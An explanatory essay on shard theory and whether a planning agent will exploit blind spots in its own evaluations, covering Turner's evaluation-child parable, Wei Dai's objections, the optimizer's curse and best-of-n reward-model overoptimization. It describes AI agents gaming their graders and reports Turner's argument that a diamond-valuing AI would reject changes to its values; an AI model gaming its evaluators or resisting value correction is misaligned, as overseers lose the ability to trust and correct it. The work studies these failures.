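# Will a planning shard agent exploit the blind spots of its own shards?

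## Shards, graders and Turner's argument

Shard theory is an account of how brains and trained AI systems come to have values. In 2022 Alex Turner, one of the alignment researchers who developed it, argued on the forum LessWrong that an AI built to find highly rated plans will look for plans that fool the rater, while an AI moved by learned values, or "shards", will not. Readers objected that an AI with shards also makes plans and has to judge them, so a capable one should eventually find plans that fool its own shards.

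*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) collects twelve essays on the idea, and Turner's argument runs through three consecutive ones. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, by Turner and Garrett Baker, describes what goes wrong when an AI aims for a high rating. An adversarial input here is a plan rated far higher than it deserves. The excess is an upward error, and a blind spot is a kind of plan on which a rater makes a large upward error. Turner wrote the other two essays alone. *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* restates the argument, because many readers had missed the point, and adds a step-by-step story of how an agent with values might think. *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* explains why such an agent should avoid the problem.

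### What a shard is

A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some situations and not in others. Turner also calls this a "value". Someone who values doing well at school, for example, has a shard that favours, across a range of situations, the actions and plans that lead to learning and good grades.

Turner's main example is a candy shard made of if-then rules. If the thing at the centre of view looks like candy, the shard makes the person grab it. If hunger is above 50, sugar level is below 6 and the person's half-formed plan makes candy look obtainable, the shard sets getting candy as a subgoal. If someone says "candy" and hunger is above 20, the shard makes the person salivate. These thresholds are only illustrative. A person's actual candy shard would hold a few thousand such rules, built up over a lifetime by tens of thousands of rewarding experiences.

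Rules like these can produce a plan because they connect to the rest of the mind. A plan generator proposes a plan or a change to one, a world model predicts the result, and the shards activated by that prediction support or oppose the plan. Turner's example is a schoolboy who has a shard for working hard. Before class, his friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. His world model predicts that the talk will keep his game shard active and that he will daydream through maths. The hard-work shard responds to how much he is likely to learn, so the low forecast triggers a query that identifies the conversation as the cause. The plan generator then supplies the subgoal of getting away from his friends. The boy asks one of them about problem 3 of the homework and starts walking. He feels only a slight discomfort and a wish for an excuse to leave.

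Turner calls the story speculative, and it is evidence only that one can describe such a mind in some detail. The detail matters, though, because the boy notices one predicted shortfall and repairs it, without ever looking for the plan he would rate highest.

### What a grader-optimizer is

A grader is any procedure that takes a plan and returns a rating. Turner argues against a design in which one part of an AI, the actor, proposes plans and a grader rates them, for example by how many diamonds they would produce. The designers then train the actor to aim at high ratings.

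Turner's argument is about what a trained agent aims for when it makes decisions. This differs from tampering, where an AI breaks into the machinery that computes its ratings, because the grader in Turner's argument need not exist physically. An agent could choose plans by how highly Albert Einstein would rate them, even though Einstein is dead. The argument is also separate from the use of reward in training. Developers may reward an AI for touching a diamond, and so shape what it does later, without producing an AI that cares about the reward.

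Even so, some readers took the argument as an attack on any agent that rates its plans before choosing. In December 2022 Turner clarified that a grader-optimizer is an agent whose main or only aim is a high output from a grader. Someone who thinks of five things to do with their brother today and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimizer, even though they rated the options. Someone whose only goal in life is to find and carry out the plan they would rate as most fun is one. If a plan sounded wonderful but both people knew it would be no fun, the grader-optimizer would gladly carry it out, while the other person would turn it down.

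Turner's alternative is a values-executor, an agent that chooses plans for their expected effect on what it values, such as the number of diamonds. It may well use a grader to help choose plans.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner's parable shows the contrast most clearly. A boy has been goofing off at school, and his mother can change what he cares about. She can make him care extremely strongly about doing what she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, which produces the boy Turner calls evaluation-child. Or she can make him care about working hard and behaving well, which produces value-child, the boy who walked away from the Fortnite talk.

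At first the two children behave alike. Then evaluation-child, who chooses plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, gets a little smarter. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which raises her opinion of any plan that involves being near him, though she doesn't notice this. Evaluation-child works a bit less and spends more time around the gym. As he gets smarter still, he searches his model of her for faults, as one might with a computer program. Perhaps the model rates good plans at 8 or 9 but returns 10 million if he scribbles a strange sequence on a blackboard with his head cocked at 63 degrees. If he became smart enough, he could compose an argument so persuasive that the model would give it the highest rating it can express, and his plans would no longer have anything to do with school. Value-child also gets smarter, but he keeps working hard.

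Turner's reasoning comes to this:

1. Evaluation-child's only aim is a plan that his model of his mother rates as highly as possible.
2. Her judgement, and so his model of it, has blind spots. Some plans that involve no hard work get higher ratings than any plan that does.
3. As he gets smarter he becomes better at finding highly rated plans, and a plan in a blind spot is, by his own standard, an excellent find.
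4. So he will search for errors in her judgement and act on them.
5. Value-child picks plans because he predicts that they will lead to hard work and good behaviour.
6. A plan whose only merit is that it would earn an undeserved rating does not lead to hard work.
7. So value-child has no reason to search for such plans, although he may still choose one by mistake.

The second premise is an empirical prediction. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. Turner expects a superintelligent actor to find the weaknesses in a grader for simple goals, such as petting dogs or planting flowers, just as it would in a grader for human values, and infers that the problem is the design rather than the difficulty of the goal.

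The sixth premise is easy to accept, but it is weaker than it seems. Value-child has no reason to choose a plan he recognises as a trick, but he too acts on a forecast of how much work a plan will lead to, and that forecast can be wrong.

### The optimizer's curse

Turner describes evaluation-child's trouble as an extreme case of the optimizer's curse, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. When someone rates several options and picks the one with the highest rating, that rating tends to be too high, even if each option's rating is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. This is because an option is more likely to be picked when it has been overrated.

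Ben-Haim (2019) sets out the proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, comparing the winner with the option that is truly best. The winner's true value is no higher than the best option's, and its rating is no lower. The winner's error, meaning its rating minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which is zero on average.

The size of the excess depends on the errors and on the number of options. In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, all the options are equally good, and the ratings have independent errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Ben-Haim reproduces their results for small numbers of options. The figures for large numbers come from *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions for the Mean* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014), which computes the average maximum of many normal draws.

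| Options compared | Average upward error on the winner, in standard deviations of the rating error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |
| 100,000,000 | 5.71 |

Equal options are the worst case, since even perfect ratings could not separate them. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives revised figures for three options with equally spaced true values. With a gap of one standard deviation between neighbours, the average excess is 0.54, down from 0.85 for equal options, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. With a gap of two, the excess is 0.21 and the chooser is right 92% of the time. Errors also matter less when the options share them. If a company overestimates the oil in a field, every scheme for developing it looks too good, but the mistake does little to favour one over another.

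These results support Turner's argument less directly than the parable suggests. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't make the decision bad. When all options are equally good, picking the top-rated one leads only to disappointment. Under normal errors, the overestimate also grows very slowly with the number of options. Going from a million options to a hundred million adds less than one standard deviation. Considering more ordinary plans with ordinary errors therefore doesn't lead to a plan like the scribbles on the blackboard.

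Turner's phrase "extreme, horrible optimizer's curse" fits a different pattern of error, in which a few rare plans receive enormous ratings they do not deserve. Suppose one plan in 100,000 falls in such a blind spot. Someone who considers three plans at random has about a 0.003% chance of meeting one. Someone who considers a million will meet about ten and choose one of them. An actor that studies its grader can work out where the blind spots are without relying on luck. These cases require both a rater with blind spots and a search wide enough or targeted enough to reach them.

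This is also why Turner rejects argmax over all possible plans (picking the plan with the highest rating) as a model of an ideal agent. Such a search covers every blind spot, even if no part of the agent aims for high ratings.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler proposed treating each rating as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior expectation of how good such options usually are, which marks down options that look too good. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities are supposed to come from. Turner has a similar doubt, drawn from a passage on the wiki Arbital, that a wide enough search will also find and magnify any flaw in the prior.

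Turner thinks that the curse comes in degrees and cannot be avoided altogether. A researcher weighing three projects might be grumpy while considering one of them and wrongly pass it over. This is a real error but not a disastrous one, because people overestimate the plans they ordinarily consider by fairly small amounts.

### Three claims about values

The last of the three essays explains why an agent with shards should stay at the mild end. Turner first claims that values need not be robust everywhere. If the candy shard lost its salivation rule, or its hunger threshold fell from 20 to 14, the person would still value candy. Similarly, a pupil who cares slightly more about grades and practises test-taking tricks will probably do well at school, as will one who cares slightly more about learning and forgets a quiz because of a physics book. But if the concept of a flower replaced that of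 candy throughout, the person would eat flowers when hungry. A grader facing a search over all plans has almost no room for error, since a single badly overrated plan can be chosen.

The second claim is that values steer the search and are not its target. Turner calls "maximize my candy value" a type error. The candy shard produces grabbing, subgoals and salivation, and may contain no number to maximize. One could define a number, such as the firing rate of the shard's neurons, and search for whatever maximizes it. Turner expects this search would probably find something that activates the shard without leading to candy, even in a person who really cares about candy. So Turner accepts that shards have blind spots, and denies only that the agent's own search aims at them.

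Third, Turner claims that reflective agents, which can predict the results of their own thinking and choose what to think about next, will avoid fooling themselves, because a fooled agent ends up with less of what it values. An agent whose values steer its search could still blunder into a blind spot while looking for diamonds, and a wider search would give it more chances to do so. Turner's argument therefore depends on the agent foreseeing such mistakes and avoiding them.

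## The objection: more planning finds more plans that the shards misjudge

If an agent searches widely enough, it can come across a plan that its shards misjudge and act on it, even if it has no wish to be fooled. Turner accepts that shards have such blind spots. A capable shard agent would search widely, because hard goals require it to consider many plans, including kinds unlike anything in its training.

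In a LessWrong discussion in February 2023, one commenter described how this could happen in a common type of AI. One network predicts what actions would lead to, another proposes promising actions, and a third estimates how good the results would be. The agent looks ahead through many sequences of actions and takes the first step of the one with the best estimated outcome. If the third network greatly overrates some outcome, a sequence leading there looks best and the search returns it, even though no part was designed to deceive the others. Training removes the errors that the agent runs into, but a new environment can lead the search to others.

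The discussion's running example was the "liemond", an imaginary object that fits the agent's concept of a diamond but isn't one, and is much easier to make. Another commenter doubted that the agent would ever make one, because an agent rewarded for finding real diamonds would study geology or ask jewellers, and neither leads to liemonds. The first commenter replied that an intelligent agent also reasons its way to new ideas. For example, someone who values saving lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that their minds can later be uploaded to a computer, even though that person's past experience of saving lives never involved computers.

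### Wei Dai's exchange with Turner

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, pressed the objection in the comments on Turner's parable of the two children. Wei Dai argued that an AI that holds back will lose a fair contest to one that picks the best plan it can find, so it would be nice if safety did not require giving up argmax. Turner thought this was backwards, because an agent that searches every possible plan must spend effort protecting its judgement against its own search. Turner thought the agent would do better to rule out large parts of the space of plans and decide what is worth thinking about.

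Wei Dai replied that the agent still picks the best of the plans it has left open, which may include a misleading one. Wei Dai suggested that Turner might only mean that agents should not argmax over the *whole* space of plans, and that designers should try to reduce the risk from misleading plans. Turner accepted the first part but thought the second missed the point, which was that designers should not build agents that are *motivated* to find such plans. Turner also disliked calling ordinary thought a restricted argmax. Turner estimated that most of Turner's own planning sessions involve at most three plans, and that most of the thinking consists of the habits and predictions that produce those plans.

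Turner did concede that "there is indeed a risk you'll find an adversarial plan", and asked how large it was.

Wei Dai cited human history as evidence. People are shard agents on Turner's account and already plan in the selective way Turner recommends, yet they fairly often fall for scams, join cults or invent crazy ideologies. Turner pointed out that most of these cases involve an adversary, someone shaping an idea to win over victims. Wei Dai agreed that this happens, perhaps with Scientology, but thought that many crazy religions, ideologies and philosophies came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Because of the point about religion, Turner raised an earlier estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are, but added that the major religions have presumably evolved to be persuasive without anyone planning it.

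A single person rarely comes across a dangerous idea, but a society often does because so many people are thinking. Wei Dai argued that an AI as capable as a whole society would have to search as much as the society does, and so might be just as likely to find dangerous ideas. It could be more likely to find them if it searches further, or if they are more common among the unfamiliar plans it considers.

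The analogy between a society and an AI is inexact. People duplicate one another's thinking, so an AI might match a society's competence with fewer distinct plans. But when one person comes to believe something mad, others can usually refuse to go along, and a single AI has no one to disagree with it unless its designers provide someone. The historical evidence is also informal. Turner's reply depends on what proportion of harmful movements began with honest error rather than manipulation, and nobody in the exchange measured this.

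### The charity funders

Wei Dai also discussed an analogy that Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, had drawn with the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its funders consider many more proposals than an ordinary member does, and some applicants write theirs specifically to win money. Nobody concludes that grant-making is doomed because funders choose the proposals they rate highest. Funders know that some proposals will mislead them, so they try to make their evaluations harder to fool.

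Turner answered that funders can't choose the world they live in, and it contains people who want status and power, so they are sensible to make their evaluations harder to game. But someone designing a system from scratch to do good would be foolish to fill it with agents that try to impress the funders, especially if those agents might become smart enough to write out the funders' decision procedure as a computer program.

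This is a good answer about where hostile proposals come from, but it is less effective against the original objection. A funder with only honest applicants can still overrate some of them, and picking the highest-rated few out of thousands will favour the overrated ones. The funder cares about doing good, not about being impressed, and so is a values-executor in Turner's sense, but still needs to evaluate proposals carefully.

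Turner and Wei Dai also disagree about how much hardening can achieve. Turner imagined enhanced humans spending 5,000 years assessing a plan, and argued that some plan would impair their thinking and make them return a huge number. Wei Dai would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving the evaluators, without looking at the plan, and then return an error message if looking still seemed unsafe. Turner replied that this procedure would also have to work perfectly on every possible plan, or it would fail. Being able to refuse a rating seems more useful than Turner allows if the agent only has to assess the plans it actually comes up with. In the long term, Wei Dai wants to understand correct reasoning well enough that people and AIs could safely consider any plan, or at least know which ones to avoid.

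### Value-child and the amateur surgeon

The commenter tailcalled applied the objection to Turner's own example, in a private exchange that Turner reproduces in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*. In tailcalled's version, value-child reads popular neuroscience and learns how distraction works in the brain. He also reads that surgeons can treat various conditions by operating on the brain. The next time he predicts that he will be distracted in class, his world model includes a new cause, the lack of brain surgery to make him more hardworking. He asks a friend to perform the surgery, and it kills him.

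Every step uses the same mental processes that got him away from the Fortnite conversation. He acts on a factual mistake about what his friend can do with sharp objects because he cares so much about working hard, not because he is trying to impress anyone or get a high rating.

Turner agreed that value-child could do this and that it would be an upward error. Turner wrote that shard agents cannot simply avoid serious errors of this kind, but "they aren't seeking them out on purpose". Value-child therefore still differs from evaluation-child, who would go looking for such a plan. But Turner also concedes the objection's main point, that good values and a selective search do not by themselves stop an agent from choosing a disastrous plan.

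Turner adds that shards can also mislead one another. Someone's taste for luxury might push them to buy a golden laptop and to dwell on how the purchase stimulates the economy and so helps people, which wins the support of their altruism. People usually call this motivated reasoning. One part of the mind is shaping a plan to exploit another part's blind spot, even though the person as a whole doesn't want to be fooled. Turner expects the problem to disappear once an agent is smart enough for its shards to reach an agreement with one another.

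### How the risk grows with the number of plans

Turner's question about the size of the risk has a simple answer if we assume some numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in a million falls in a blind spot, and that each plan an agent considers is an independent draw from the same pool. The chance that at least one of n plans falls in a blind spot is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

| Plans considered | Chance of meeting at least one blind spot |
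|---|---|
| 15 (five sessions of three plans) | 0.0015% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 766,500 (ten such sessions a day for 70 years) | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

Under these assumptions, Turner is right that a person can plan the week without worrying about plans that their shards misjudge, and Wei Dai is right that a society can't expect to avoid them. But the one-in-a-million rate and the independence are both invented. An agent with good habits of thought might propose plans from blind spots far less often than chance would, while one that learns to propose whatever its shards have rated highly before might do so more often. An agent that comes across such a plan also may not carry it out, since it may check the plan again or ask someone else.

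### Is planning a search at all?

The arithmetic assumes that an agent draws up plans and picks the one it rates highest. Several commenters doubted that thinking works like this. One compared the brain to image generators, which start from a model of what plausible pictures look like and nudge the result towards a description. A brain might similarly start from plausible plans and nudge them towards ones that work. If it tested only whether plans work, with no sense of what is plausible, it would produce nonsense. Charles Foster, who gave Turner feedback on the essays, argued that sampling from plausible plans that fit a goal and searching for the highest-rated plan are different pieces of code with very different outputs.

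Another commenter replied that the two are nearly the same, and gave a mathematical argument. Let x be a plan and p(x) the probability that the agent's plan generator would propose it without regard to the rating. Let U(x) be the plan's rating and π(x) the probability that the agent ends up choosing it. Suppose the agent sets π so as to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[U(x)] − λ KL(π‖p)

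The first term is the average rating of the plans chosen under π. KL(π‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(x)/p(x)) under π. It is zero when the agent chooses plans exactly as often as its generator proposes them, and it grows as the agent favours plans that the generator would rarely propose. The positive number λ sets the price of doing so. The best choice is

π(x) = p(x) exp(U(x)/λ) / Z

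where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call this distribution π*. The quantity to be maximized equals λ ln Z − λ KL(π‖π*), and since a KL divergence is never negative, it is largest when π = π*. So an agent that maximizes its expected rating, minus a penalty for unusual plans, ends up sampling from its plausible plans with extra weight on the highly rated ones. The commenter, who used λ = 1, noted that this isn't quite the same as conditioning on success, which keeps or discards each plan outright.

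Foster accepted the mathematics as at least roughly right but not the conclusion. The formula gives the best *distribution* over plans, but drawing one plan from that distribution is not equivalent to finding the single plan with the best score. Another commenter illustrated the difference with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. If you ask it five times for a 600-token essay praising a company and keep the most positive, the result will probably be reasonable. If you instead score every possible essay on how positive it is, with an allowance for how probable it is under the model, the winner might well be the word "good" repeated 600 times. The KL penalty doesn't have this effect, because it applies to the whole distribution and a single repetitive essay makes up very little of p.

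Foster is right about the algorithms, but sampling doesn't always protect the agent. Suppose again that one plausible plan in a million falls in a blind spot, and that the agent samples from the plans that pass its own check. If one plan in ten would really work, blind spots make up about 0.001% of the plans that pass. They make up half if only one plan in a million would work, and 99% if only one in a hundred million would. A similar limit applies to the formula. If ordinary plans all have about the same rating, a one-in-a-million blind spot gets as much weight as all of them together once its rating is about 14λ higher, since ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8. Sampling therefore works well on problems for which the agent already has good ideas, but much less well on the very hard problems for which people would most want a superintelligence. The commenter who gave the formula similarly said that the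 interesting cases are those in which success is extremely unlikely beforehand. Foster expected mostly nonsense in those cases, while the commenter thought a more capable system might have large effects on the world.

Wei Dai raised the same difficulty about softmax, a rule that chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its rating. A commenter had argued that real agents need something like softmax, because predictions about the distant future are so uncertain that argmax would select noise. Wei Dai could not see how this helped, since softmax almost always picks an option whose rating is far enough above the others.

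Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the KL penalty as a common countermeasure in reinforcement learning, where it keeps a system close to a policy its designers trust. They also warn that a reward can lead to very bad situations even if it rarely differs from what the designers want. The protection depends on where p comes from. As one commenter pointed out, if the agent updates its sense of a plausible plan according to what has worked before, it needs a way of judging what worked, and that judgement can have blind spots too.

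Sampling can also go wrong in ways unrelated to blind spots. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (2025) examines agents that choose each action by using a model to predict what they would probably do, given that they will succeed. The model's forecast of success assumes that the agent's later actions will follow its usual habits, but the agent will choose those actions in the same goal-directed way. Such an agent might avoid a good shortcut because it would usually be careless on the next stretch. Predicting the agent's usual habits more accurately does not fix this, because the agent will not be following them.

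Turner argues that human planning cannot be a search over all plans with a few implicit restrictions, because the brain has no test that would reject every misleading plan. This is a good reason not to describe people as using argmax over all plans, but Wei Dai's objection concerns the plans that people do consider.

### Choosing the best of many answers

Researchers can use language models to measure the effect of a wider search. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to the same prompt, a reward model (a second model trained to predict human preferences) rates them, and the system keeps the top-rated one. Raising n widens the search without changing anything else.

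Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran the best-known experiments, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To measure upward error, they needed a reference score for each answer, but having people rate every answer would have cost too much. They used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement, and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then used a small model to choose the highest-scoring of n answers, and the large model to rate that choice.

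As n rose, the small model's rating of the winner kept climbing, while the large model's rating climbed at first, then levelled off and could fall. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more data, were less prone to this. The researchers measured the strength of selection by how far it moved the system from its ordinary answers, using the same KL divergence as above. For best-of-n this is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the large model's rating followed the curve d(α − βd), where α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), after which further search makes the chosen answer worse.

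This supports an important part of the objection, because picking the top-rated answer was enough to favour the reward model's mistakes. The model writing the answers was not trying to exploit the reward model, and every candidate was an answer it would have written anyway. But the decline was gradual, and n had to grow enormously to add a little to the KL divergence, so the experiments show no sign of the sudden collapse in the story of evaluation-child.

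The best-of-n set-up also differs from a shard agent. Its reward model was a separate network applied at the end, with no influence on which answers the first model wrote. A shard, on Turner's account, also influences what the agent thinks about next. Turner's *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* argues that a reflective agent would use this influence to avoid plans likely to fool it. The best-of-n system could not do this, because it had no way to predict that the next thousand answers would mostly add mistakes, or to decide to stop.

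## Turner's reply: the agent does not want to fool itself

A shard agent, unlike the best-of-n system, could notice that more searching is likely to do harm. Turner's reply depends on this ability, not on shards being hard to fool. Besides value-child's amateur surgery, Turner concedes two ways an agent might choose a plan that its shards badly misjudge. First, an outside adversary who wanted value-child to work as little as possible might control everything he saw. *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans* predicts that value-child's own reasoning would then lead him into a blind spot. Second, one shard might mislead another, as with the golden laptop.

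Turner's claim is narrower. In the third essay, on the website TurnTrout, Turner accepts that a misleading plan can fool a diamond shard, but argues that the shard "won't bid for a plan where it fools itself", meaning it won't support such a plan. The luxury shard gains a laptop by misleading the altruism shard, but a diamond shard gains nothing by misleading itself, because it would end up with fewer diamonds.

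### Choosing what to think about

An agent decides what to think about as well as what to do. Turner's everyday example is a writer wondering whether another five minutes of thought would improve a blog post. The writer's world model forecasts the results of thinking, just as it forecasts the results of crossing a room, and the shards active at that moment respond to the forecast. The argument then goes as follows:

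1. Choosing a line of thought is a decision, so shards steer it.
2. An agent that values diamonds can therefore compare two lines of thought before following either. It could look for better ways to synthesize diamonds. Or it could explore plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences, which might persuade it that running the simulation produces diamonds.
3. It predicts that the second line of thought would leave it with a false belief and few diamonds.
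4. The diamond shard responds to the predicted number of diamonds, so it supports the first line of thought.
5. The agent never gets as far as the plans that would have fooled it.

To avoid fooling itself, the agent only has to know that a certain kind of search tends to turn up misleading plans, even if it couldn't see through such a plan once it was looking at one. The same reasoning applies whether an agent values paperclips or hard work, so Turner expects smart agents to avoid fooling themselves whatever they value.

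One of Turner's examples shows how this protects an agent with a serious flaw. A man is kind and considerate except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. He knows this, so he stays away from the house and tries to get rid of the trait. He doesn't need good judgement inside the house as long as he never goes in. But avoiding it works only because he knows which house it is and starts out somewhere else.

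Charles Foster illustrated what goes wrong without this kind of foresight by writing a mock stack trace, the list of nested steps that a program prints when someone interrupts it. The imaginary program is an argmax agent that has listed every possible plan and is feeding them to the grader one at a time, including the misleading ones, to find the best. It considers what would happen if it carried out each plan, but never the consequences of its method for generating plans. If it considered those, it would realise that rating every plan will turn up one that fools the grader, and it would abandon the method. Foster thought that future language models might understand this just from reading an article about the optimizer's curse.

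Turner also sketched a program for an agent that does ask the second question. It begins with a plan to do nothing, considers five changes at a time, and adopts the first one that raises the predicted number of diamonds. A plan can be a decision to search further, so the agent can reject a search it expects to go badly. Turner says the sketch leaves a lot out. As written, the agent would still adopt any change whose results the world model or the diamond shard overrates.

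### What counts as an error

Turner's example of a plan that sounds wonderful but would be no fun distinguishes the two kinds of agent only because both people know the plan is a trick.

A commenter illustrated this limit with an agent that wants a million dollars. The agent could tamper with its memory so that it believes it is rich, but it would reject this plan because it predicts that it would have no more money than before. It could also print counterfeit notes. If its training left it valuing counterfeit notes as much as real ones, it would be satisfied with this plan both before and after carrying it out, even though the people who trained it would see an error.

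An agent that tries to avoid errors therefore needs some standard by which its own ratings can be wrong. Wei Dai had described trying to improve one's judgement so as to search more widely without taking too much risk. Vivek Hebbar asked what "improve" would mean, and offered a framework. Suppose the agent is loyal to an ideal utility function U, such as what it would want after far more thought and learning. It can't calculate U, so it uses an evaluator E to approximate it. Suppose the agent then uses E to rate the plan "search widely and do whatever E rates highest". E can predict that, because of its own flaws, some plans will score very highly on E but poorly on U, and that this search would find them. It therefore gives the plan a low rating, and the agent doesn't carry it out. In the same way, E would favourably rate a plan to replace it with a new evaluator that it predicted would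 be closer to U.

Wei Dai found this tempting but doubted that anyone knows their ideal function. Wei Dai had read about one proposed ideal, coherent extrapolated volition (roughly, what people would want if they knew more and thought better), on a blog, and might yet decide that it was a bad idea. It was also unclear what Wei Dai had been approximating before reading the blog. Wei Dai had more ordinary reasons for believing in blind spots: some past decisions now seemed mistaken, and other people did obviously crazy things. The remedies, also ordinary, included looking for patterns in past mistakes, working through ethical dilemmas and talking to carefully chosen people.

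Foster suggested a simpler standard, by which a plan is misleading if it does well on the agent's foresight evaluation ("How good do I think this plan is?") and badly on the hindsight evaluation ("How good was it, really?"). This covers mistakes about what will happen, as when an investment turns out to be riskier than an adviser thought, and mistakes about how much one will like the result, as when someone is talked into trying coffee and finds it disgusting.

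Hindsight is a poor guide in the worst cases, though. Value-child doesn't survive the surgery and so can't regret it, and a convert may look back on joining a cult as the best decision of their life. An agent would instead have to judge the predicted result by its *present* values.

Turner answers, in an appendix to the essay on TurnTrout, that no ideal function is needed. In his view, a person is "shards all the way down, and all the way up", not a bundle of crude rules plus a refined utility function that the rules are meant to serve. For an agent that values diamonds, a plan is misleading if it leads to fewer diamonds than predicted, and an evaluator is better if the agent expects it to lead to more diamonds.

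This gives a clear meaning to errors about what will happen. It doesn't cover errors about what a diamond is, because the agent measures those with its own concept of a diamond, as with the counterfeit notes. Turner regards the second kind of error as a separate problem from the optimizer's curse. If a parent likes latte and their child likes mocha, the child just wants a mocha and isn't looking for drinks that the parent would think overrated.

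### Blind spots the agent cannot foresee

A search through hostile superintelligences is an easy case because its description makes the danger obvious. The amateur surgery is a harder case because nothing warned value-child that he was considering a kind of plan he judged poorly. He thought he was fixing a problem with his concentration.

Turner accepts that an agent may mispredict where a line of thought will lead, but he expects such mistakes to stay unlikely because the agent isn't trying to make them. That is a good reason to expect fewer mistakes than evaluation-child would make. But the best-of-n experiments showed that choosing the top-rated option favours errors even when nothing is trying to produce them.

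Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that one plan in a million falls in a blind spot and that each plan is an independent draw. If the agent's foresight catches 99% of the plans in a blind spot before the agent considers them seriously, one plan in 100 million gets through.

| Plans considered | Chance that a blind spot gets through, with no filter | With a filter that catches 99% | Share the filter must catch to keep the chance at 1% |
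|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63% | 1% | 99% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 9.5% | 99.9% |
| 100 million | Almost 100% | 63% | 99.99% |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | 99.995% | 99.999% |

A fixed filter lets the agent search a hundred times more widely at the same risk, but beyond that the risk rises again. To keep the risk constant, the filter has to miss only a tenth as many blind spots each time the search grows tenfold. The agent might be able to improve the filter that much, since the intelligence that lets it consider more plans should also help it understand its own weaknesses. Turner's argument shows that the agent has a reason to improve the filter, but not that it can do so fast enough.

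The agent could also stop searching. If the real merits of plans follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 million plans is on average only 0.85 standard deviations better than the best of a million. An agent that knew the larger search would raise its risk from 1% to 63% would rarely think it worthwhile. Reflection helps Turner's case most here, because the agent can decline to search further without being able to identify a single bad plan. But on problems where only a very rare plan works, an agent that stops early could fail to find it.

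It also requires the agent to know roughly how common its blind spots are, and a clean record is weak evidence of that. If a million independent plans have caused no trouble, the agent can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three in a million. At that rate, a search through 100 million plans would run into about 300 blind spots. The record also leaves out any blind spots that the agent never recognised, so it may look cleaner than it should.

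Real blind spots wouldn't be independent draws either. If the same mistaken belief affects both the plan's rating and the filter, the filter will tend to miss the bad plans that matter most. Value-child would have needed to doubt what he had read about surgery, but he would have used that same reading to check the plan. But an agent that knows it is ignorant about surgery could rule out thousands of bad plans at once by asking a doctor.

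### Does getting smarter bring the curse back?

Turner raised a version of this worry in a footnote, as an imaginary conversation he wrote between himself and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The imagined Soares suspects that Turner has only moved the hard part of the problem somewhere less obvious. If an AI with a powerful diamond shard keeps improving itself, he asks, doesn't getting smarter amount to considering more options, which brings the curse back?

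Turner answers that an AI that cares about diamonds won't want to become "smart" in a way that deludes it. If it can predict that an upgrade would do this, it will reject the upgrade, because the delusion would lead to fewer diamonds. The imagined Soares replies that the AI still has to solve the alignment problem for its successors. Turner agrees that the AI faces this kind of problem, but thinks it has advantages that human designers lack and expects it to succeed.

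The answer depends on the condition "if it can predict". Some upgrades would let the agent think of new kinds of plan, and it would have to judge beforehand how well it would assess them. It could upgrade in small steps and test its judgement after each one, but it would still need tests that reveal the new blind spots.

The real Soares made a different objection in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022), a response to Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). Turner's post describes how developers might train an AI to produce diamonds by rewarding it for reaching them. Soares doubted that the AI would come to care about diamonds in the first place. He argued that tasks requiring thought would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world, and that the AI might end up caring about glittering things or being near diamonds.

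Soares also argued that such a mixture of goals might change unpredictably once the AI reflected on it. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but someone can still drop a nuclear bomb that kills as many. A person who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant strangers, or less about the people in front of them. The stronger feeling does not always win, either. Someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group, and feels only faint unease about it, may still stop after thinking it over.

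This objection concerns which values survive reflection, whereas the imagined Soares asks whether a wider search will fool an agent whose values have already survived it. Turner's answer to both has the same form. An AI motivated mainly by diamonds will predict that losing its interest in them would lead to fewer diamonds, so it will avoid plans that change its values that way. In the parable, value-child also thinks about how his values might drift. He sometimes eats too much candy and strengthens his candy shard more than he meant to, but his values gradually settle.

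In the discussion of *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Turner conceded that the AI would also develop other shards, and considered a badly formed diamond shard one of the main ways the story could fail. Turner called the loss of shards during reflection "a live and legit worry", but thought it most likely for a shard that directly opposes other powerful ones, as the pleasure of mocking a rival group opposes kindness. Shards for making diamonds and staples only compete for materials, so they could bargain to use one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples.

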